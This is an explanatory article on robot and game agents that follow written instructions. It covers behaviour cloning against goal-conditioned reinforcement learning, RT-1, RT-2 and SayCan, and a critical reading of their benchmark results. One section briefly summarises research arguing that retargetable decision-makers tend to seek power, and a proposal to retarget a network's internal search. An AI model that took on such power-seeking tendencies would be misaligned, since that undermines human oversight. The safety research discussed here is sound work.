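# Robot and Game Agents That Follow Language Instructions: Goals, Prompts or Neither

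## Policies, goals and instructions: what is being compared

A language-conditioned agent is a neural network that takes in pictures and a written instruction and outputs actions. In robotics, the pictures come from cameras, and the actions are movements of an arm and its gripper. In games, the pictures come from the screen, and the actions are key presses and mouse movements. Many of the robot systems are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are built from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 183 contributions from 2017 to 2026 and described VLAs as the dominant framework for robots that learn to handle objects. Well-known language-conditioned robot systems include RT-1, RT-2, Octo, OpenVLA and the π series.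 SIMA is a similar agent that plays video games.

Most of these agents learn mainly by imitation. People steer a robot by remote control, someone attaches a sentence to each recording, and the network learns to produce the actions that the person produced. This training does not test whether a drawer opened. So although it is natural to say that "open the drawer" gives a goal to the finished robot that obeys it, the sentence might work as a goal does in reinforcement learning, as a prompt does for a language model, or merely as a way to select one of several stored routines. These possibilities look the same in routine laboratory use, but they lead to different behavior when someone moves the drawer, phrases the request oddly or asks for something that no demonstrator ever did.

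### Two training objectives

A policy is a function from what an agent observes to the action it takes next. The notation π(a | o, ℓ) means the probability of action a given observation o and instruction ℓ. The observation usually includes one or more camera images and often the robot's joint positions. The action for one arm is a short list of numbers, and many recent policies output a sequence of these actions at once.

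Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the actions that demonstrators took in the same situation. It adjusts the network's weights to maximise

Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ),

averaged over all recordings and their instructions, where oₜ and aₜ are the observation and the demonstrator's action at time step t. Some papers minimise the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action, which comes to the same thing if one assumes normally distributed noise of a fixed size.

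The sum has no term for consequences. If the demonstrator moved the gripper two centimetres left, that is the right answer, and a miss adds the same amount to the sum whether it would have knocked over a glass or harmed nothing. One result is compounding error, in which a small slip puts the arm where no demonstrator's arm ever was and makes the next prediction worse. *LUMOS* (Nematollahi, DeMoss and colleagues, 2025) cites Ross and Bagnell's result that, for a cloned policy with error rate ε, the expected shortfall over a task of T steps grows on the order of T²ε, so a task twice as long has about four times the shortfall.

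Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning starts from outcomes. The policy π(a | s, g) takes a goal g as an extra input beside the state s, acts, and collects reward for reaching g. Training maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, g) ],

where r is the reward under goal g, γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the expectation runs over the agent's own behaviour. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, treat a goal as a test on states: a function that returns 1 for every state in which the goal holds and 0 for the rest. Their agent receives −1 at each step on which the test fails. Any route to a passing state will do, and a shorter one scores better.

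A sentence can take the place of g. In *DAIL*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the objective of language-conditioned reinforcement learning this way, with a reward that depends on the instruction. So the two kinds of training differ in the source of the score, not in whether the input contains words.

Writing about VLAs tends to blur this distinction. Sa and colleagues describe a VLA policy as one trained to reach a goal state that the instruction implies, and they add an indicator that equals 1 when the last observation satisfies the instruction. Their behaviour-cloning loss for imitation learning contains neither the goal state nor the indicator. A human judge, a second model or a hand-written check determines the indicator's value after the robot has finished. For a purely cloned policy, the demonstrator had the goal in mind and the evaluator checks whether it was met, but it takes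 experiments to find out whether the network holds anything that corresponds to it. Some developers add reinforcement learning after imitation, and those policies are trained on the outcome as well.

### Universal value functions and hindsight relabelling

Reinforcement learning systems commonly estimate a value function V(s), the total reward that an agent can expect from state s onwards. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) added the goal as a second input. Their function V(s, g) estimates the value of state s for an agent pursuing goal g, so one network covers a space of goals. In the simplest case, every goal is itself a state, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for entering it. They tested this on a grid of four rooms. The training goals were all in three of the rooms, but the policy derived from the learned values could still reach goals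 in the fourth. This transfer was possible because the network represented goals with the same features as states and its training had already covered the states of the fourth room.

Sentences have no such geometry. Xie and colleagues show the effect of this with an experiment that replaces language with arbitrary code numbers. An agent on a grid had ten possible destinations and up to 512 codes, each standing for one destination. With 1,024 random trajectories to learn from, a standard algorithm reached the right place reliably when there were fewer than about 16 codes. Its success fell sharply as the number of codes grew, although the destinations stayed the same, and doubling the network's parameters did not prevent this. At 512 codes, there were on average two trajectories for each. To handle new wordings, an agent has to learn which ones are alike from something other than its own trials,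 and in practice it learns this from pretraining on text.

Hindsight relabelling means attaching a goal or description to a recorded behaviour according to what the behaviour achieved. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain it with a string of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent must match a random target string. Beyond about 40 bits, an exploring agent will practically never hit the target, so it only ever receives a reward of −1 and has nothing to learn from. They therefore store each step of an episode twice, once with the original target and once with the string on which the episode ended. Under the second label, the failed episode is a success. The same learning algorithm solved strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. The method needs a function that takes any state and returns a goal which that state satisfies. When the task is to push a box across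 a table, the function can simply return the position of the box.

Relabelling also brings imitation closer to goal-reaching than the two formulas suggest. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) had an agent repeatedly label its own trajectories with the goals they reached and then imitate them, and proved that this optimises a bound on the reinforcement learning objective. But their agent collects new trajectories with its latest policy in every round, whereas a robot policy cloned once from a fixed set of recordings does not. In *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, Zhang and Stadie (2022) compared cloning with Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action leads to, and found that Q-learning did better on relabelled data. Adding the cloning loss to Q-learning for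 all actions made the results worse, and adding it helped only when it was limited to actions that the Q-learner estimated would bring the agent closer to the goal. A plausible explanation is that a relabelled trajectory may reach its goal by a detour, which cloning copies.

### Sentences and pictures as interchangeable goals

When goals are expressed in language, mapping states to goals becomes the hard part. One state can fit many sentences. In an example from *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023), the same state can satisfy both "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow". Many other states fit no instruction that anyone would give, so the method in *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) looks for moments when the robot has interacted with an object. *HIGhER* (2019) trains a model to write an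 instruction that fits the state reached, using the agent's own past successes as examples. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a pretrained vision-language model for this, since nobody directly observes which instruction a robot's failed attempt satisfied.

Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, found a way around the problem for imitation that needs little annotation. Operators steered a simulated arm with no set task, playing with the door, drawer, block and buttons in the scene. The software cut the play into windows of one or two seconds and treated the last frame of each window as a goal image that the preceding actions had reached. For under 1% of the data, annotators also wrote an instruction that would take the agent from the first frame to the last. Two encoders, one for images and one for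 sentences, mapped both into a single space of vectors z, and one policy π(a | s, z) learned from all the data by behaviour cloning. Lynch and Sermanet call this multicontext imitation learning. At test time, the policy received goals only as sentences.

The language-conditioned policy succeeded on 68.6% of single instructions across 18 tasks. A policy trained and tested with goal images alone succeeded on 66.4%, a difference within the margin of error. On chains of four tasks, the figures were 52.1% and 53.0%, respectively. A sentence could therefore carry as much usable information as a picture of the desired result, even though nearly all the control skill came from unlabelled play.

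This is weaker evidence that either input works as a goal. All the tests took place in one simulated room with a fixed set of objects. A policy that had learned 18 flexible routines, and used the vector z only to choose between them, could get the same scores. The paper's second experiment does not rule that out. Lynch and Sermanet tested about 15,000 instructions in which synonyms replaced the trained wording. A version of the policy built on a pretrained language model succeeded on 60.2% of them, compared with 37.6% for the version that learned language from scratch. They stress that these instructions required no new behaviour.

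Nematollahi and colleagues, and later Kotb, Weber and colleagues (2026) in *DreamFormer*, still define g as either a goal state or a sentence and call the result a goal-conditioned policy. Both systems train the policy by reinforcement learning inside a learned simulation of the robot's world. The reward measures how closely the simulated run matches the demonstrator's run, step by step, and includes no separate term for reaching g. In these papers, "goal-conditioned" therefore describes the policy's input, and readers can infer little from it about what training selected for.

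### What prompting means

A prompt is the text or other context that a user gives a trained model at run time to select what it does. Pretraining a language model means maximising log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), the log-probability of each next piece of text given the pieces before it, over a very large collection of documents. The documents are not labelled by task, so the model has to infer from the context what sort of text it is continuing, which is why a prompt can steer it afterwards. A capable model given half a recipe will finish it. If the same model, with the same weights, is given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word alone, it will continue with the French for the fourth. This is in-context learning, which means picking up a new task from examples in the input with no change to the weights.

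Language-model pretraining is formally behaviour cloning with writers as the demonstrators. An instruction to a cloned robot policy and a prompt to a language model are therefore formally the same kind of input, since both are context that a network uses to predict what a person would do next. Prompting is distinctive because a prompt can be long, mix examples with requests and background, and elicit behaviour that no training document contained in that form. A robot policy that responds to only 18 sentences also conditions on context, but calling those sentences prompts would explain little.

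An instruction can also be both a prompt and a goal. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) applies hindsight relabelling to language models. It treats the instruction as a goal and, once the model has produced an output, replaces the instruction with one that the output satisfies. The method also includes a loss that lowers the probability of an output under the wrong instructions. This is meant to keep the model from producing the same output whatever the instruction is, a fault that robot policies are also prone to.

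### Retargetable through its input

A system is retargetable through an input if changing only that input, with the weights fixed, can make the system bring about very different outcomes. This property matters when deciding whether to call a system an optimiser, which is roughly a system that steers towards some outcome from many starting points. If an agent only ever opens drawers, it is hard to tell whether it steers towards open drawers or has a habit of opening them. If the same agent brings about whatever outcome someone names, its ability to steer is not tied to a particular outcome.

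The forum post *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines a general-purpose search as one that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. Passing in a different goal retargets the search. A route-finder is an example, since it accepts any start and end point. The post argues that such a search can be efficient as well as general, because good rules of thumb tend to depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. Straight-line distance, for instance, helps with planning road trips to most places. The post therefore predicts that training on varied problems will tend to produce retargetable search inside neural networks.

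A companion post by the same writer, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, uses that prediction as the basis for a safety proposal, which is to find the search process inside a trained network and set its target by hand. Several commenters doubted that a trained network would contain such a process. One cited the chess engine Stockfish, whose search could in principle aim to keep as many pawns as possible. The commenter argued that Stockfish would lose most of its strength with a new target, because its shortcuts for judging positions and its endgame tables are only useful for winning. The writer conceded that people, similarly, mostly "operate out of cache", reusing stored answers when they could search for new ones.

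Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a formal version. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that a decision procedure with parameter θ ends in A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is one rearrangement φ of the parameter such that, for every θ,

p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) implies p(B | φ·θ) > p(A | φ·θ).

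Turner and Tadepalli count a procedure as retargetable from A to B if every parameter setting that favours A has a counterpart that favours B. In their Pac-Man example, A is death by a nearby ghost and B is survival to eat a cherry or an apple. An agent that maximises a utility function qualifies, because swapping the utilities of death and the cherry swaps the choice. A six-row table also qualifies if Pac-Man dies when the parameter θ is 1 and lives when θ is anything from 2 to 6. A uniformly random chooser qualifies trivially, because it never favours A. The definition is deliberately broad, because Turner and Tadepalli want to show that very different procedures will, for most parameter settings, prefer the larger set of outcomes, which is often the one that keeps options open. In their main case, θ is the reward function and the procedure is the whole training process, so retargeting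 means training a new policy.

To argue that a robot with fixed weights is an optimiser, one must show that changing its instruction retargets it, but this is far from sufficient. Pressing a jukebox's buttons retargets it too, and a jukebox is not an optimiser. An optimiser differs in how wide a range of outcomes its input can specify, including outcomes that nobody recorded, and in whether it still reaches the outcome when something gets in the way.

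### Three readings of an instruction

Take a table with a spoon and a fork on it, and the instruction "put the spoon to the left of the fork".

On one reading, the instruction is a goal to achieve. The sentence stands for a test on states, such as "the spoon's horizontal position in the camera image is smaller than the fork's, and both lie on the table". Many arrangements pass this test. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a policy this way. A function checks whether each new state satisfies the instruction and returns the reward, and every episode begins with an instruction that does not yet hold. If the instruction is only a goal, the robot may achieve it by any means. A robot that finds the spoon stuck to the table could move the fork to the right instead, and one that finds the spoon already on the left has nothing to do.

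As a prompt to interpret, the sentence is evidence about what a person would do next in this scene after such a request. The network fills in many details that the words leave out, such as how far left to move the spoon and how fast. Other context, such as an added "gently" or a demonstration of how this household lays its table, should also affect the result. The robot would be unlikely to move the fork, because people who receive this request move the spoon.

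The remaining possibility is that the instruction only retrieves a trained behaviour. Some feature of the sentence, perhaps only the words "spoon" and "left", selects a routine, and the words have no further effect. "Put the fork to the left of the spoon" also contains those words, so it might well retrieve the same routine.

| What changes | Goal to achieve | Prompt to interpret | Key to a trained behaviour |
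|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the fork | The spoon ends up left of the fork's new position | The spoon follows the fork, as far as the training data resemble the new layout | The spoon goes where it usually went |
| The wording becomes "the fork should have the spoon on its left" | Same outcome, once the words map to the same test | Usually the same outcome, perhaps in a different manner | Wrong routine or none, unless the new sentence lies close to a trained one |
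| Someone pulls the spoon out of the gripper | The robot fetches it again, by another route if need be | The robot does what demonstrators did after such mishaps; without examples, anything may happen | The arm carries on with an empty gripper |

These predictions are less clear-cut in practice than in theory. A stored routine can include tracking the spoon by camera. An agent with such a routine will cope with a moved spoon and may even pick up a dropped one, so success in these cases counts only against the crudest version of the key reading, in which the routine is a fixed path through space. Rewording the instruction does little to separate goals from prompts, because an agent may pursue goals and still handle paraphrases badly.

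Failure is also ambiguous, because an agent that fails may have the wrong goal or may be pursuing the right one badly. Xie and colleagues tested several methods on unfamiliar tasks in BabyAI, a simple grid world with written commands. Goal-conditioned behaviour cloning succeeded on 94.4% of commands to open something and 27.4% of commands to put one object next to another. Their reinforcement learning method, whose training did use a reward that depends on the instruction, reached 99.0% and 49.1%. Relations between two objects were hard for both methods, so a robot that misplaces the spoon may still have the right goal.

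Ordinary success rates cannot show which reading is correct, because the demonstrators were pursuing goals. In familiar scenes with familiar sentences, a good copy of their actions achieves those goals, whatever happens inside the network. Distinguishing the three readings requires testing on instructions and situations outside the training data.

### Five kinds of novel instruction

Claims that a robot "follows new instructions" cover very different abilities. Here, an instruction is new if it is absent from the recordings that pair instructions with actions. A model that has never moved a whisk may still have learned from thousands of photographs of whisks. If the recordings include the spoon-and-fork task, new instructions can differ from them in five ways.

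- Reworded: the task is familiar and the sentence is new, as in "set the spoon down on the fork's left-hand side".
- Recombined from known verbs and objects: the recordings contain cups, forks and the placing of one thing to the left of another, but never "put the cup to the left of the fork".
- Naming a new object or concept: "put the whisk to the left of the fork", or "put the spoon on the Norwegian flag", where the motion is ordinary and the difficulty lies in finding the right thing in the image.
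- Asking for a new behaviour: "spin the spoon on its back", a motion that no demonstrator made.
- Going against what is usually done in the scene: every recording at this table ends with the spoon on the left, and the instruction asks for it on the right.

The thousands of synonyms in Lynch and Sermanet's test all count as reworded instructions. They also showed their robot putting a block in a trash bin. This task was not among their 18 test tasks, but it appeared in the recorded play, so it was not novel in this sense.

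A single request can be novel in more than one way, and these kinds of novelty can't be ranked by difficulty. "Put the spoon to the right of the fork" may use only words and movements that the robot has mastered in other tasks, but a policy that ignores its instruction and performs the usual task will always fail on it. The same policy can score perfectly on reworded requests for the usual task.

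## RT-1 and RT-2: robot control with and without web pretraining

Google's robotics researchers released RT-1 in December 2022 and RT-2 in July 2023. RT stands for Robotics Transformer, and a transformer is the type of neural network behind modern language models. Both systems control the same robot, a wheeled base with one arm and a two-fingered gripper, and learned from largely the same demonstrations, which people recorded in office kitchens. RT-1 is a small network designed for robot control. RT-2 is a large vision-language model, pretrained on web data, that its developers trained to output arm movements as well as sentences.

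RT-1 and RT-2 are a natural comparison but not a controlled one, because they differ in size as well as pretraining. RT-1 has 35 million parameters and the largest RT-2 has 55 billion. RT-1 also had some pretraining. Its vision layers came from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its sentence encoder had already learned from text, but it learned to connect pictures with sentences only from the robot data.

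### From a sentence to a movement in RT-1

For *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) collected about 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months. The demonstrations cover 744 instructions, nearly all of them simple commands that name one or two objects. Of these, 337 take the form "move X near Y", 162 are for taking an object out of a container and putting it on the counter, and 130 take the form "pick X". Most of the rest involve putting things into containers, opening and closing drawers, standing objects upright or knocking them over. Nine extra tasks include pulling a napkin out of a dispenser.

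For each recording, software chose an instruction and a random arrangement of the scene, and an operator then carried out the instruction with two virtual-reality controllers. The instructions therefore came before the actions, whereas Lynch and Sermanet's annotators wrote theirs after watching recorded play. Because of the random choice, similar counters appeared with many different instructions, usually with a few objects that the task did not involve, so the images alone were not enough to predict the actions and the words were useful.

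Brohan and colleagues define the policy's objective as maximising a reward that is 1 when the robot carries out the instruction and 0 when it does not. But they train the policy by behaviour cloning and use the reward only to restrict the data to successful demonstrations.

RT-1 chooses an action three times a second, using the instruction and the six latest camera images. An existing network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, first turns the instruction into a single vector, or embedding, so the rest of RT-1 has no access to the individual words.

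A vision network processes each image. Its layers produce feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording how strongly some visual feature is present at each place in the image. The instruction changes these maps through feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, a method that Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, developed for answering questions about pictures of simple solid shapes. Each feature map F_c becomes

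FiLM(F_c) = γ_c F_c + β_c,

where learned functions compute the numbers γ_c and β_c from the embedding. A large γ_c amplifies the feature, a γ_c of zero removes its variation across the image, and a negative γ_c inverts it. In effect, the instruction sets some of the vision network's parameters.

FiLM can single out a kind of object but has no direct way to single out a place, because it applies the same γ_c and β_c at every position in the image. For "pick apple", the layers might amplify features that respond to round red objects, which would make the apple stand out wherever it lies. Perez and colleagues found a similar effect in their own network, whose correct answers relied on image regions near the objects in question. RT-1 can therefore, in principle, follow an object that someone has moved, although its design doesn't guarantee this. Brohan and colleagues initialized the FiLM layers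 so that they changed nothing at first, which preserved what the vision network had learned from ImageNet.

The vision network outputs 81 vectors for each image, one for each cell of a nine-by-nine grid. Another module compresses these to 8, and a transformer takes the 48 vectors from six images and outputs an action. An action consists of eleven numbers: seven for the arm and gripper, three for the wheeled base, and one that selects whether to move the arm, move the base or end the episode. RT-1 divides the range of each number into 256 bins and outputs a probability for every bin.

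Bins help with cloning when operators do the same task in different ways. Suppose half the operators steered left around a can and half steered right. A policy that predicts a single bell curve will centre it on the average path, which hits the can, while bins allow a separate peak for each route. When Brohan and colleagues replaced the bins with a normal distribution, success fell from 97% to 68% on trained instructions and from 76% to 43% on unseen ones.

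### What "unseen" meant for RT-1

The full RT-1 succeeded in 97% of trials with trained instructions, 76% with unseen instructions, 83% with distracting objects on the counter and 59% with new backgrounds. The best scores among three other network designs trained on the same data were 72%, 52%, 47% and 41%, respectively. The distractor and background trials used trained instructions in changed scenes. The distractor trials used only three instructions, such as "pick coke can", with up to nine other objects on the counter.

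Only the 76% figure concerns new instructions. Google's announcement of *RT-1* (Gopalakrishnan and Rao, 2022) defines an unseen task as one whose skill and objects each appear in the training data, but never together. The paper's appendix lists 53 such instructions, 30 of them of the form "move X near Y". One is "move sponge near apple", while other instructions with sponges and apples stayed in the training data. None of the 53 uses a synonym, an unfamiliar object or a new movement.

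The 76% score on unseen instructions probably represents 16 successes in only 21 trials, which would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to 90%. The main text mentions 21 unseen instructions instead of 53, and every score for unseen instructions in the paper is a multiple of 1/21, rounded to the nearest percent. It is also unclear whether the 97% figure covers more than 200 instructions, as in the paper's results section, or more than 700, as on the project page.

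Pretraining already helped RT-1 with these recombinations. Without ImageNet pretraining, its score on unseen instructions fell from 76% to 43%. Variety in the robot data also helped. Removing the quarter of the tasks with the fewest demonstrations left 97% of the data but lowered the score to 67% on unseen instructions and 86% on trained ones.

Another experiment suggests that when RT-1 learned an object with one verb, this was of limited help with another verb. Brohan and colleagues added simulated recordings of the robot picking up objects that were absent from the real demonstrations. The real robot could then pick up these objects in 87% of trials, but it succeeded in only 33% when asked to move them near something else, although it had plenty of practice moving other objects. The switch from simulation to reality was probably not the main obstacle, since picking worked so well.

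The RT-1 paper has no separate test of reworded instructions. *VLATest* (2024) gave seven robot policies altered versions of standard commands, and average success fell by 32.8% for picking up objects but by only 1.7% for moving one object near another. OpenVLA, which includes the language model Llama 2, was among the more robust policies.

### RT-1 under a language-model planner

People seldom phrase requests in the style of RT-1's training data. SayCan, a system from Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, deals with this by placing a language model in front of the policy. The robot has a fixed menu of skills, each with a short label such as "pick up the sponge". Given a user's request i and the current state s, SayCan chooses the label ℓ with the highest value of

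p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ).

A language model supplies p(ℓ | i), the probability that the labelled skill is a sensible next step for the request. The factor p(c | s, ℓ) is the estimated probability that the robot will complete the skill if it starts now. The robot carries out the chosen skill, and SayCan adds its label to the language model's text. The scoring then repeats until "done" scores highest.

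In Ahn and colleagues' example of a spilled drink, a language model on its own may generate a suggestion to use a vacuum cleaner even if the kitchen has none. SayCan can select vacuuming only if it is on the robot's list of skills, and a listed skill gets a low score when the robot can't currently perform it.

The estimate p(c | s, ℓ) is a value function like those Schaul and colleagues proposed, with a sentence in place of the goal state. Ahn and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for carrying out the labelled command and 0 otherwise, so SayCan includes goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. But the policies that moved the arm in their experiments came mainly from behaviour cloning and received only the label.

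Brohan and colleagues later used RT-1 to control the arm and tested 15 long requests, such as "How would you bring me two different sodas?", which took nearly ten steps on average. The system planned 87% of them correctly. It carried out 67% both in a kitchen that resembled the training rooms and in an unfamiliar one. With BC-Z, the cloned policy from the original SayCan, in place of RT-1, it carried out 53% in the familiar kitchen but only 13% in the unfamiliar one.

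One request on the RT-1 project page began "Roses are red, violets are blue" and went on to ask for rice chips and a napkin. RT-1 didn't have to interpret the verse, because the language model translated it into labels and RT-1 received those one at a time. RT-1 only needs to respond correctly to a limited set of commands, which it could do even if each instruction were just a key to a trained behaviour.

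### RT-2 writes actions as text

RT-2 combines the language model and the policy in one network. To build it, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) started from two vision-language models, PaLI-X (in versions with 5 billion and 55 billion parameters) and PaLM-E (12 billion). Both output text one token at a time. A token is a short unit, such as a word, part of a word or a number.

The researchers presented robot control as question answering. Each camera image comes with a question asking what action the robot should take to perform the task. The answer is a string of eight whole numbers, such as

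1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217.

The initial 1 is a flag that sets whether the episode continues or ends. The next three numbers are the change in the gripper's position, the three after that are the change in its rotation, and the last is how far it opens. Each number except the flag identifies one of 256 bins, as in RT-1. The robot makes the small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the model receives the same question again. A single task may take dozens of rounds, according to Lee (2026) in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. The 55-billion-parameter version runs in the cloud and completes one to three rounds a second.

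PaLI-X already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the researchers used those tokens for the action numbers. PaLM-E did not, so they trained it to use its 256 least-used tokens for actions. During robot control, software blocks all tokens that do not form a valid action.

RT-2 needs no new parts to output robot actions. It learns to predict the next token, whether that token continues a caption or encodes a demonstrator's movement. Learning to predict the movements is behaviour cloning. A cloned policy's instruction is formally similar to a language model's prompt, and in RT-2 the instruction is actually part of a text prompt, in the same format as a question about a photograph. RT-2 also processes the instruction's words together with the image, whereas RT-1 compresses the whole sentence into one vector beforehand.

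Later researchers have revised the encoding. *VLA-0* (2025) notes that finer control needs more bins, and so more tokens, and that a reused token may lose its original meaning. Its own policy writes the numbers as ordinary text. *Actions as Language* (2025) uses phrases such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters" to draw on what the model already learned about quantities. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), the model can write usable movements in its normal vocabulary even before any training on robot data.

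Training on robot data alone could make a vision-language model forget what it learned from the web. Brohan and colleagues therefore kept web data in the mix, which they call co-fine-tuning. Robot data made up about half of the mix for PaLI-X and two-thirds for PaLM-E. They compared three ways of training the PaLI-X version, using trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and environments:

| Training | 5 billion parameters | 55 billion parameters |
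|---|---|---|
| On robot data, without pretrained weights | 9% | not tested |
| Pretrained, then robot data only | 42% | 52% |
| Pretrained, then robot and web data together | 44% | 63% |

Most of the gain came from the pretrained weights. Keeping web data in the training data added eleven points for the large model and two for the small one. The small model's average combines a rise from 24% to 60% with the easier unfamiliar objects and a fall from 50% to 29% against the harder backgrounds. Greater size did not make up for a lack of pretraining. The 5-billion-parameter network without pretrained weights scored 9%, while RT-1, with under 1% of the parameters, scored 32% in the same kinds of trial.

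More recent work also supports pretraining. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, turned 24 vision-language models into robot policies and tested them in simulation. Policies that started from pretrained weights consistently outperformed those trained from scratch, but a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it would control a robot. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) found that training on vision-language data alongside robot data improved performance on unseen tasks and helped policies recognise unfamiliar objects, while performance on familiar tasks stayed about the same.

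### Unfamiliar objects and places

The main comparison between RT-1 and RT-2 covers instructions seen in training and more than 280 tasks in unfamiliar conditions, mostly picking up and placing objects. Brohan and colleagues divided each unfamiliar condition into easier and harder trials. Among the new environments, for example, a kitchen sink was classed as easier and an office desk as harder.

| Trials (easier / harder) | RT-1 | RT-2 from PaLI-X, 55 billion | RT-2 from PaLM-E, 12 billion |
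|---|---|---|---|
| Trained instructions | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 31% / 43% | 70% / 62% | 84% / 76% |
| Unfamiliar backgrounds | 71% / 9% | 96% / 48% | 75% / 71% |
| Unfamiliar environments | 26% / 14% | 63% / 35% | 36% / 33% |

Web pretraining made no difference on trained instructions, but across the unfamiliar conditions RT-1 averaged 32% success and both versions of RT-2 averaged 62%. RT-1's earlier 76% on unseen instructions came from a test that used only familiar objects. Typical instructions in the unfamiliar conditions are "pick octopus toy" and "pick egg separator", which combine a trained verb with a noun absent from the robot data.

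RT-1 did much worse in the background trials that used more unfamiliar objects. In the easier trials, the robot handled mostly familiar objects, such as a Pepsi can, and RT-1 scored 71%, close to the PaLM-E version's 75%. The harder trials also used unfamiliar objects, such as a wrist watch, and RT-1 dropped to 9% while the PaLM-E version scored 71%. The harder trials also had more varied backgrounds, so the objects may not account for the whole drop.

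Some trials probably did not require the robot to recognise the noun. RT-1 succeeded in 43% of trials with the harder unfamiliar objects, perhaps because reaching for whatever looked easiest to grasp was sometimes enough. The PaLM-E version had another advantage because, as Brohan and colleagues disclose, PaLM-E's original training data included robot images that can resemble the test scenes, although it included none of the arm movements that these trials measured.

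In the harder new environment, four instructions asked the robot to push something left or right, and three asked it to point at something. The robot data has no skill called pushing or pointing, so these instructions come closest to asking for a new behaviour. But the paper reports only combined scores of 35% and 33% for the whole group, and most of the other instructions in it were ordinary requests to pick or move things.

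### The "emergent" trials

Brohan and colleagues call abilities "emergent" if they come from web pretraining and go beyond the robot demonstrations. They expected nouns, relations and other visual concepts to transfer, but not new motions. To measure this transfer, they ran 38 instructions five times each on every model, under matched conditions.

| Category | Example | RT-1 | RT-2 from PaLI-X | RT-2 from PaLM-E |
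|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | "push coke can on top of heart" | 16% | 82% | 36% |
| Reasoning | "move apple to cup with same color" | 16% | 46% | 43% |
| People | "move coke can to taylor swift" | 20% | 53% | 43% |
| Average | | 17% | 60% | 40% |

The Taylor Swift trial became the best known. The robot faced photographs of Swift, Tom Cruise and Snoop Dogg, and had to take the can to the right one. Lee quotes Karol Hausman, then a member of the team, recalling "huge, huge excitement" because Swift appeared nowhere in the robot data. The PaLI-X version scored 53% on the three celebrity instructions, or 8 successes in 15 trials. Choosing photographs at random would produce at least 8 successes in about one of every eleven sets of 15 trials. The celebrity trials alone are weak evidence that the robot recognised anyone, but the gap between 60% and 17% over all 190 trials per model is far too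 large to be due to chance.

Smaller differences within these results mean little. On the arithmetic instructions, PaLM-E succeeded in 7 of 20 trials (35%) and PaLI-X in 5 of 20 (25%). Brohan and colleagues attribute this difference to PaLM-E's different pretraining data, but it amounts to only two trials.

The trials show "emergent" abilities in the paper's sense, because RT-2 carried out instructions that nobody had demonstrated, such as moving a can to a celebrity's photograph or an apple to a "vaso verde" (Spanish for "green cup"), far more often than RT-1 did. Researchers who study language models often use the word for something stronger, an ability that smaller models lack and that appears once a model is large enough. The paper has no evidence for that, because its comparison of model sizes leaves out these 38 instructions. Its comparison of training with and without pretrained weights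 leaves them out too, so the trials do not isolate the effect of pretraining from that of size, although it is hard to see how a robot policy could have learned what Taylor Swift looks like except through pretraining.

In Google DeepMind's announcement, *RT-2*, Chebotar and Yu (2023) explain that the team first looked for tasks that would need both web knowledge and robot experience, and then defined the three categories. This is a reasonable way to test whether transfer happens at all, but it does not measure the success rate for whatever new request a user might make. Outsiders could not measure that rate themselves because Google never released RT-2's code or weights, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Later comparisons with OpenVLA use a successor called RT-2-X.

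"Transfer" would describe the results more plainly. Each of the 38 instructions is to pick something up or move one thing to another, and the robot needs the web knowledge to work out which thing and where. In the paper's most striking demonstration, the robot likewise used web knowledge to choose a rock when asked for something to hammer a nail with, but it only picked the rock up.

The rock demonstration used a variant of RT-2 that writes a short plan before each action. For the instruction "Bring me a drink", it wrote "pick 7up can", and for an instruction to move all the objects together, its plan was to move a green can near a bag of chips. In these examples, the model turned an unfamiliar request into a command like those in its robot data, then output the movement for that command. SayCan does much the same with two separate models, but its planner receives no image of the scene. Brohan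 and colleagues showed examples of the RT-2 variant but did not measure its success rate.

### More nouns than verbs

The RT-2 researchers report that the model gained no new motions from web data. Its physical skills stayed within the range of the robot demonstrations, though it could apply them in new situations. It performed poorly at wiping with a towel, using tools, folding, and grasping objects by a particular part such as the handle. The researchers attribute this to robot data that contained too few kinds of skill. RT-1 likewise could recombine familiar concepts but could not produce a completely new motion.

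A robot can fail at a familiar motion when the object is unfamiliar. In trials with a smaller RT-2 that had learned to push blocks around a table, the arm went to the right object when asked to push a pen or a banana, but training on blocks had not prepared the model for how these objects would move. The pen rolled off the table, and the arm pushed the banana too far from its centre of mass to control it.

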